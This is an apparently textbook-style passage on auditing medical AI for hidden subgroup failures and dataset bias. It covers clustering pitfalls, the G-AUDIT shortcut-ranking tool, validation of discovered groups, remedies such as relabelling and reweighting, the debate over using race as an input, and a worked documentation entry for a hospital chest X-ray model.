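
Splitting the images into flagged and unflagged groups produces nearly the same range of accuracy as the 15 clusters. The split would produce that range for any model with these overall results, even one with no hidden subgroups. The clusters partly reproduce this split because the clustering used the model's predictions. Measuring performance on held-out images does not solve the problem, because the method also uses each held-out image's prediction to assign it to a cluster.

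Bissoto and colleagues found a more extreme case in their 2025 paper, a cluster of skin lesions with 721 benign images, 17 malignant ones and an accuracy of only 5%. At least about 680 of the benign images must have been false alarms. Malignant lesions are rare in that dataset, so any set of flagged images would consist mostly of false alarms.

The 2026 paper argues that differences in prevalence cannot explain all the gaps, because sensitivity and AUROC also varied and do not depend on prevalence. That is true, but both metrics depend on how the auditor selected the images. Sensitivity will be high in any cluster selected for high predictions and low in any cluster selected for low ones, so the 98% sensitivity in A5 is not evidence that the model works especially well there.

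AUROC has a similar problem, because it falls when the images compared have similar scores. Suppose the scores of images with and without an enlarged heart follow bell curves of equal width, with an overall AUROC of 0.86 and a specificity of 94%. The AUROC among the flagged images alone would be about 0.69. Cluster A5 had an AUROC of 0.67, with a margin of error of 0.03, and the paper reports that only A5's AUROC differed significantly from that of the other images. Cluster A11's AUROC of 0.79, with a margin of error of 0.02, also looks significantly different, but its images were notable for low predictions. Cluster A10 had the second-lowest accuracy, but its AUROC was 0.87, as good as the overall figure.

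Little of the headline gap is therefore clear evidence of hidden failures. The margins of error are also probably too small, because they treat every image as independent, while CheXpert Plus averages more than three images per patient. The links with image view and support devices are better supported, because they describe what the images have in common and don't depend on whether the model was right.

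An auditor can separate real failures from the effect of sorting in two ways. One is to repeat the clustering without the model's predictions (γ = 0) and see which gaps remain. The other is to compare each image in a cluster with images outside it that received the same predicted probability. If 60% of images with a score of 0.8 show an enlarged heart outside the cluster but only 30% do inside it, the failure is real, because the same score corresponds to a lower chance of an enlarged heart in that cluster.

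### What demographic lists miss

Despite those reservations, the study supports the conclusion that an audit list limited to demographics can miss large gaps. The artificial tags and the chest drains are the best evidence for this, because in both cases the researchers knew which images had the feature and could measure its effect directly.

Adding more demographic fields, such as religion, marital status or more detailed ethnic groups, would miss many of the same gaps. These fields would not show, for example, which patients have a pacemaker. Fields that describe the image would help more. CheXpert Plus already records the projection, and the model's sensitivity was 59% for PA images and 46% for AP images. That difference is larger than the one between men and women (48% and 46%) or between patients under and over 60 (51% and 45%).

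Demographics may still matter. Patients who have their X-rays taken in bed are often old or very ill, so a cluster of AP images may partly be a cluster of frail patients. The effect-size rule also makes small groups hard to detect. Black patients supplied 5% of the test images and would have had to supply about 14% of a cluster to be linked with it. No cluster was linked with them, so subgroup discovery alone would have missed a gap that the ordinary check by race found. The model gave false alarms on 11% of Black patients' images without an enlarged heart, compared with 6% for White patients.

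The descriptions also depend on the tool. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, the range of accuracy was similar but the clusters were different. Four were linked to lung diseases and one to older patients, while the link with body mass index disappeared. An auditor who runs only one version could wrongly conclude that age does not matter.

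### Ranking the recorded fields

An auditor can also look for shortcuts before anyone trains a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA built G-AUDIT for this purpose. It scores each recorded attribute on two measures (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, 2025). A journal published the work in 2026, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

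The first measure, utility, is how much the attribute reveals about the label. If H is the uncertainty about a value, A the attribute and Y the label, then:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of skin photographs from two clinics, and 30% of the lesions are malignant at one and 5% at the other. The uncertainty about the label is 0.669 bits, and knowing the clinic reduces it to 0.584. The clinic therefore removes about 13% of the uncertainty, although it says nothing about how any lesion looks. (G-AUDIT also adjusts the figure for chance and for the number of categories.)

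The second measure, detectability, is how well a model can predict the attribute from the data. The tool trains a separate model to predict the clinic from the photograph and measures how closely the predictions match the truth. It does this separately for malignant and benign lesions, because otherwise the model could guess the clinic just by recognising cancer. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both measures, since a model can't use an attribute it can't detect.

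The team applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, after leaving out images with missing metadata:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

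The three highest-ranked attributes describe the photograph rather than the patient, so an audit of age, sex and skin colour would have missed them. They are probably proxies for the camera or clinic, and the team could still detect them after resizing every image to the same dimensions.

To estimate how much damage a utility as small as 0.05 could do, the team added an artificial mark to images, varied how often it matched the label, and tested the trained models on images where the mark pointed to the wrong answer. At the utility found for the real attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and its link with the label reversed completely.

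The tool also works on text and tables. In clinical notes labelled for stigmatising language, medical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. That does not rule out harm by race, because about 95% of the paediatric patients in those records were Black. In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature, so a model could learn which patients staff had measured instead of how ill they were.

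G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes, so it would not have found the pacemakers. It also looks for shortcuts and doesn't check whether groups are underrepresented. Skin colour had a utility of zero because it barely helped predict whether a lesion was malignant, but a model trained on few images of dark skin could still fail on them. An auditor therefore also needs the representation ratios and subgroup tests. Drenkow and colleagues add that an expert has to judge the top-ranked attributes, since a real sign of disease would also score high on both measures. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues suggest the simpler check of training a model on the metadata alone and seeing how much the images add.

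Software can sometimes estimate a missing metadata field from the image. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, trained models to predict named attributes such as age band and image quality, then corrected the predicted probabilities using a small set of images with known metadata. Their system gives each estimate a reliability score, which is 1 when one category has a probability of 100% and 0 when every category is equally likely. With four age bands and probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the score is 0.32. Clinicians can understand a result for "poor image quality" more easily than one for an unnamed cluster. However, the system can find failures only in groups defined by the attributes its developers chose.

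### Confirming a discovered group

A cluster is useful when someone can say what its images have in common, but people often get this wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 groups of everyday photographs and asked them to describe where an object-detection model failed. Some groups came from DOMINO or a similar method, and others were random samples of the model's errors. The researchers then tested the model on other photographs that matched each description.

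Participants described real failures more often when they saw groups from the two methods than random errors. But a description that fitted more of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct, and different people often described the same group differently. The task may be even harder with medical images, because the relevant differences can be too subtle to see.

In the chest X-ray study, Bissoto and colleagues describe cluster A0 as men with a high body mass index. The model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in this cluster, so they suggest that a hospital could send such patients for manual review. Judging by its margin of error, the 10% figure is based on only about 35 cases. In the ordinary subgroup results, sensitivity was 48% for men and 47% for patients with a body mass index over 40, about the same as for everyone. The study did not test heavy men as a separate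 group, so the description could still be right, but it needs that test before anyone acts on it.

Olesen and colleagues set a better example. Their clusters suggested that wires from heart monitors might affect a model that detects atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), so they labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters. Among images without atelectasis, 95% in the worst cluster showed wires, compared with 10% in the best. Among images with atelectasis, 50% in the worst cluster showed wires, compared with 99% in the best. This is what would happen if the model treated wires as a sign of disease. Labelling a few hundred images was enough to make the idea worth testing, although the labellers were not radiologists.

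For a discovered group, an auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Ask at least two clinicians to describe the cluster independently, without seeing the model's predictions. Mix in images from other clusters so that they do not find a pattern merely because they expect one.
2. Turn the description into a rule that anyone can apply without the model, such as "a pacemaker is visible".
3. Collect images of new patients who fit the rule and of others who don't, and have radiologists label them.
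4. Decide the smallest gap that would matter, then test the model on the new images.
5. Correct for every description tested, including those that came to nothing.

The second step removes the circularity because the rule does not depend on the model's predictions. The third step is necessary because the worst result among 15 clusters is partly due to chance.

Suppose the auditor of the hospital's X-ray model sorts the 20,000 patients into 15 clusters. One cluster has 20 cases, of which the model missed 7, and many of its patients have pacemakers. If the model missed 10.5% of cases everywhere, it would miss at least 7 of 20 about 0.3% of the time. But the auditor tested three measures in each of the 15 clusters, and 0.3% is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.11% for 45 tests. The result is therefore a reason to investigate the cluster, but it does not establish that the model performs worse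 there.

The hospital then looks up other patients with pacemakers who had a chest X-ray in 2026, and radiologists find 35 cases among them. The hospital runs a single test on these cases, chosen in advance. The model would miss 8 or more of the 35 by chance only about 3% of the time. If it really misses 35% of such cases, the test would detect the failure about 19 times in 20. Finding 35 cases takes about 700 people with pacemakers, so the hospital may have to pool records with other hospitals.

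*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes an alternative to Bonferroni correction that resamples the data repeatedly to set limits on the gaps in a whole collection of groups at once. The method can flag groups for which the model does badly and certify those for which it does well enough. Such corrections can't fix a cluster built from the model's own predictions.

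Certifying a model as fair to a group needs more care than flagging the group. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) flags a group only if its gap is convincingly larger than a tolerance set in advance, so trivial gaps don't count as findings. But it certifies a model as fair if the confidence intervals for the gaps include zero. A group with very few cases has a wide interval that will usually include zero, so the model could pass because there was too little data. A safer rule for a hospital is to certify a group only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, and to record any other unflagged group as unresolved.

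## Deciding what to do about a gap

The right remedy depends on the cause of the gap, so the auditor first works out whether the dataset has too few patients from the group, the wrong kind of patients, faulty measurements or labels, or records that are too old. These are the main choices:

| Choice | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more data | The group has too few cases for training or testing | It is slow, and new records with the same faulty labels repeat the error |
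| Merge datasets | Another hospital has the missing patients | The model may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease |
| Change the label | The label stands for the wrong thing | A better label may be expensive or have biases of its own |
| Reweight | The group is small but its records are sound | It adds no information and magnifies errors in a few records |
| Retrain on recent data | Patients, care or equipment have changed | Recent records are few, and small groups nearly vanish |
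| Set thresholds by group | The same score means a different risk in different groups | Finding more cases in a group brings more false alarms |
| Narrow the intended use | The model fails for a group that staff can identify | The group gets no benefit, and staff may ignore the limit |
| Reject the dataset | Its faults affect the main purpose and nobody can repair them | The replacement may have the same faults, less well documented |

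### Whether adding data helps

The usual advice is to collect or merge more data. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this advice on intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital, trained again, and measured the change in accuracy for White patients, Black patients and those recorded as "Other". For comparison, they also added 1,000 more patients from the same hospital instead.

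At one hospital, adding data from any other hospital raised accuracy for White and Black patients but almost always lowered it for the "Other" group. At another, accuracy rose overall and for White patients but sometimes fell sharply for Black patients and the "Other" group, even when the extra patients came from that same hospital.

The team then tried three rules for choosing which source to add: the one with the largest share of patients from the group, the one with the most such patients, and the one whose patients were most like the hospital's own. With the main type of model, none of the rules predicted which data would help. With one of the other two types, all three rules worked, but only for Black patients.

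Tan and colleagues also recalibrated each model on 200 held-back patients. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, middle and worst choice of added hospital:

| Group | Recalibrated? | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | No | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| White | Yes | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Black | No | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
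| Black | Yes | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| Other | No | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| Other | Yes | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |

The paper concludes that choosing data well and then recalibrating gives the best results, including in the worst case. Its figures support this only for White patients. For the other two groups, recalibration made the worst case worse, probably because a sample of 200 patients includes few from small groups, so the correction mostly fits the majority. Hospitals also can't expect to match the "best" column, because the team identified the best source by looking at the test results. A hospital that had to choose a source in advance should expect a result closer to the median.

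Some of these swings are probably noise. At the second hospital described above, about 5% of patients were Black, so a test on 400 people would include about 18 Black patients. One more correct prediction would raise accuracy for that group by more than 5 points. The problem is worse in the team's second experiment, which treated three types of admission to the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV as separate sources. Adding emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the urgent group had only 17 Black patients in total. The study is good evidence against assuming that extra data will help a small group, but weaker evidence about how often extra data do harm.

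The measure that best tracked success was mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. It sets a ceiling on accuracy:

accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy

If 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for 25%, at least 15% of its predictions for that group are wrong. Data that bring the two percentages closer therefore tend to help. But calculating the difference between them requires a trained model and known outcomes for patients in the group, which a hospital could use to measure accuracy directly.

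The results also varied by hospital. At two of the 12, they improved with almost any added data, while at two others they improved little or got worse. So a hospital can't assume that a remedy that closed a gap elsewhere will close its own. It should train the model with and without the new data, then compare each group's results on enough of its own patients.

### When the label is the problem

More data can't help if the model is learning to predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example, a commercial algorithm that selected patients for programmes giving people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems applied algorithms of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the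 hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs the following year. The team compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia. These measurements matter because diagnosis counts could mislead if doctors diagnosed one group less often.

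The model predicted cost accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. The paper suggests that poverty, distrust and discrimination reduced the care they received. A model that predicted cost correctly therefore had to score Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients.

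Counting patients would not have revealed this bias. Even if the developer had trained on equal numbers of Black and White patients, with complete records and no errors, the model would have learned the cost difference at least as well, and the bias would have remained. An audit of accuracy by race would also have missed the bias if it had used cost as the correct answer.

The team trained three new models on the same kind of data with three different labels, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each ranked highest:

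| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. But the new group accounted for less of the total cost, which matters if the programme's main aim is to save money.

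The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the team kept the same model and patients but predicted a mixture of cost and health instead of cost alone, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The paper's often-quoted rise in Black patients, from 17.7% to 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, came from a simulation in which the team swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Both figures describe who would score highly, not whether patients' health improved.

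Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those predicted to be sickest. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard when the score is biased.

Choosing a better label doesn't always require a large dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a test called AEquity, which could identify the least biased of the three labels using 1,024 patients from the same health-cost case. The sample was about 3% of the data and had equal numbers of Black and White patients.

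### Reweighting, retraining and separate thresholds

Reweighting makes each record from a small group count for more in training. In the chest X-ray dataset, each patient aged 85 or over would need a weight of about 4.2 to match the group's share of the hospital's current patients. The model would still train on only 15 of their cases, and if the labelling software mislabelled one, that mistake would count about four times as much. Reweighting also doesn't help with testing, because the width of the confidence interval depends on the number of real cases.

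Retraining on recent data makes sense when care or equipment has changed. But the hospital's dataset grew by about 2,900 patients a year, so one recent year would contain about 170 patients aged 85 or over, of whom nine would be cases. The study of veterans' surgery also showed that an update can restore a model's average performance but leave a gap between groups.

Separate thresholds for each group are quick to apply but easy to misuse. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, by Coots, Linn and colleagues, uses lung cancer screening as an example. Screening is worthwhile above a risk of about 2%, where its benefits start to outweigh harms such as unnecessary biopsies. In the trial data they used, 74% of Black, 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants were above that threshold. To screen every group at the White rate, a hospital would have to lower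 the threshold to 1.2% for Hispanic and Asian people and raise it to about 2.6% for Black people. Some Hispanic and Asian people would then have scans likely to do them more harm than good, and some Black people would miss scans likely to help them.

That argument is convincing if the predicted risks are accurate in every group. If they aren't, separate thresholds can correct for the error. Suppose an X-ray score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of disease at age 50 and a 60% chance at age 90. A lower score threshold for older patients can then flag patients of both ages at the same level of risk.

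The hospital has too few cases to set such a threshold for its oldest patients. If it lowered the threshold until the model found 13 of the 15 cases, the interval for sensitivity would still run from 62% to 96%. Even that would be optimistic, because the hospital would have tuned the threshold on the same 15 people.

A correction can also fail at another hospital. Coots and colleagues describe a widely used heart failure score that assigns Black patients a lower predicted risk of dying in hospital, because Black patients died less often in the data behind it. One possible reason is that those patients had better access to heart specialists than most. In a hospital that mainly serves poor patients, the same adjustment could underestimate Black patients' risk. Coots and colleagues did not test the score in such a hospital, but the possibility is enough reason to recheck any group adjustment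 locally.

Alderman and colleagues do not endorse statistical fairness methods, because researchers are still debating whether these methods are valid. They ask developers who use one to report the reason, the method, any thresholds that differ between groups, and the results.

### Whether ethnicity should be an input

A hospital should keep race and ethnicity on record for audits. Whether the model should also use them to make predictions is more controversial.

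Opponents of using race argue that it is a social category and a poor guide to how anyone's body works, and that using it can divert care from patients who need it. Kidney medicine is their main example. Older equations for estimating kidney function from a blood test gave a higher result for a Black patient than for an otherwise identical patient of another race. This made Black patients' kidneys look healthier, which could delay a transplant or a referral to a specialist. In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, an academic organisation raises a similar concern about SOFA, a score for organ failure. It expects the score's errors to steer resources away from Black patients.

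Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that leaving race out of risk assessments harms patients of every race. Manski assumes a doctor who has accurate risk estimates and wants the best result for each patient. The doctor groups patients by everything known about them and gives each group the treatment that is best for it on average. Splitting a group further can't make the results worse, because the doctor could still treat both parts alike, and it improves them whenever the two parts need different treatment.

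Leaving race out of a risk model can harm both groups, as an invented example shows. Suppose a drug is worth taking if a patient's risk is above 10%, and groups A and B are the same size at each level of test results. Among patients with one set of results, the risk is 5% in group A and 13% in group B. A model without race gives everyone 9%, so group B goes untreated. Among patients with slightly worse results, the risks are 8% and 16%. The model gives everyone 12%, so group A takes a drug it doesn't need.

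Manski also replies to the opponents' main objections. He argues that a prediction needs only an association, so it doesn't matter whether race is biological or social. Doctors already use family history without knowing how much it reflects genes or a shared environment. Manski accepts that some patients find the use of race offensive, but does not think this justifies less accurate care. Better measurements could make race unnecessary, as has partly happened with estimates of kidney function. According to Coots and colleagues, an equation that replaces race with a second blood marker, cystatin C, is roughly accurate for all groups. Hospitals that simply gave everyone the result for non-Black patients tended to underestimate Black patients' kidney function.

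The logic is sound, but we also need to know how much patients lose when a model leaves race out. Coots and colleagues estimated this for diabetes screening, using about 18,000 people from a US health survey. They built one model from age and body mass index and another that added race and ethnicity. The model without race was clearly miscalibrated and underestimated risk for Asian people, for example. But 94% of people got the same advice from both models, and adding race increased the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%. Most people whose advice changed were close to the threshold, where screening makes little difference. The loss could be larger for a treatment with more serious consequences. The calculation also leaves out possible harms of using race, such as stigma.

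Manski's argument also assumes that the estimates are accurate, which faulty data can prevent in two ways. If the label is biased, as cost was, adding race helps the model predict the wrong thing more precisely. If the categories are too broad, correcting for them can make some patients' estimates less accurate. For example, the PREVENT heart equations, which leave out race, overestimated Asian adults' risk by 18% in Southern California. Dividing every Asian adult's risk by 1.18 would reduce the overestimate for Korean adults from 39% to 18%, but it would turn a 4% overestimate for the Southeast Asian group into a 12% underestimate.

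A developer can decide whether a particular tool should use race by building versions with and without it, both using a sound label, then comparing their calibration in each group and counting the patients whose care would change. If few would be affected, leaving race out does little harm and avoids the objections to using it. If many would, the developer should look for the measurement that race is standing in for, and use race in the meantime only if the results hold up in specific groups. The hospital doesn't face this decision with the chest X-ray model, which takes only an image.

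### The oldest patients: collect or exclude

The hospital still has to decide what to do about patients aged 85 or over. The gap is already clear, but the hospital needs more data to fix the model and show that the fix worked.

This hospital would need 45 years to collect the 7,700 patients required for a precise test. Fifteen similar hospitals could collect them in three years. A smaller sample may be enough. If a repaired model found nine in ten of 97 cases, the confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 82% to 95%, which would be good evidence that the failure had been fixed. Collecting 97 cases would take about 1,940 patients, which 11 similar hospitals could supply in a year.

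Hospitals bear most of the burden of collecting data. If two radiologists each spent two minutes on every image, 7,700 images would take them more than 500 hours in total. Patients give up some privacy. If the hospital postponed the launch until the data were ready, younger patients would also miss whatever benefit the tool offers. If it launched for everyone in the meantime, the oldest patients would bear the risk of missed disease.

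Excluding patients aged 85 or over from the model costs the hospital almost nothing, but it can make those patients wait longer. Suppose 100 people have an X-ray in a day and six are 85 or over. The model reads the other 94 X-rays and, if it clears 90% of people without the condition, moves about 13 patients up the queue. The six oldest patients then wait behind those 13, although the model never assessed them. Alderman and colleagues warn that people missing from datasets are less likely to benefit from technology built on those datasets, and in this queue the excluded patients could end up worse off than with no tool.

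The better plan combines the two. The hospital excludes these patients for now and has radiologists read their X-rays first, so the downside is a slightly longer wait for everyone else. The model still runs on their images, without affecting the queue, while the hospital pools results with other hospitals until it has 97 cases. The software must enforce the age limit itself, since staff on a busy night won't check each patient's birth date.

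This works because the group is small and easy to identify. If the model failed for half the hospital's patients, or if nobody could explain the labels, the hospital should reject the dataset.

### A documentation entry for the X-ray model

The entry below applies the STANDING Together items to the example, so that the next person who uses the model can see what the auditor found and what nobody has checked.

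| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | From 2027, the model moves likely cases up the radiologists' queue at this hospital, for adults aged 18 to 84. Radiologists still read every X-ray. |
| Dataset | 20,000 adults who had a chest X-ray at this hospital, 1,000 of them with the condition. The hospital took the images for patient care. Software took the labels from radiologists' reports. |
| Dates | Images from 2012 to 2018. The newest will be nine years old at launch. The auditor has asked for the year and scanner of each image. |
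| Reference population | All adults who had a chest X-ray at this hospital in the past year. |
| Groups checked | Age, race and ethnicity, and sex. |
| Main result | The model found 887 of 985 cases (90.1%) in patients under 85. |
| Results by sex | 448 of 500 cases found in men, 447 of 500 in women. |
| Known gap: age 85 or over | 8 of 15 cases found (53%, interval 30% to 75%). The group is 1.5% of the dataset and 6% of current patients, a representation ratio of 0.25. |
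| Possible gap: one Asian group | 13 of 20 cases found (65%, interval 43% to 82%). The broad category "Asian" hides this result. Unresolved until the hospital tests more patients. |
| Possible gap: pacemakers | 13 of 20 cases found in a cluster that includes many patients with pacemakers. A test on 35 new cases is due before launch. |
| Unknown | Performance on images taken after 2018. Results by position during the X-ray, language and insurance, and for nearly all combinations of attributes. Accuracy of the labels by age. |
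| Corrections | None. The developer did not reweight the data or set separate thresholds, and race is not an input. |
| Uses to avoid | Patients aged 85 or over, children, and pregnant patients. Any other hospital, until it has tested the model on its own patients. Clearing a patient without a radiologist. |
| Plan for the risks | Radiologists read the X-rays of patients aged 85 or over first, and the model runs on them silently. Before launch, the hospital tests the model on about 700 adults X-rayed in 2026. The head of radiology reviews this entry every year and whenever a scanner or the labelling software changes. |
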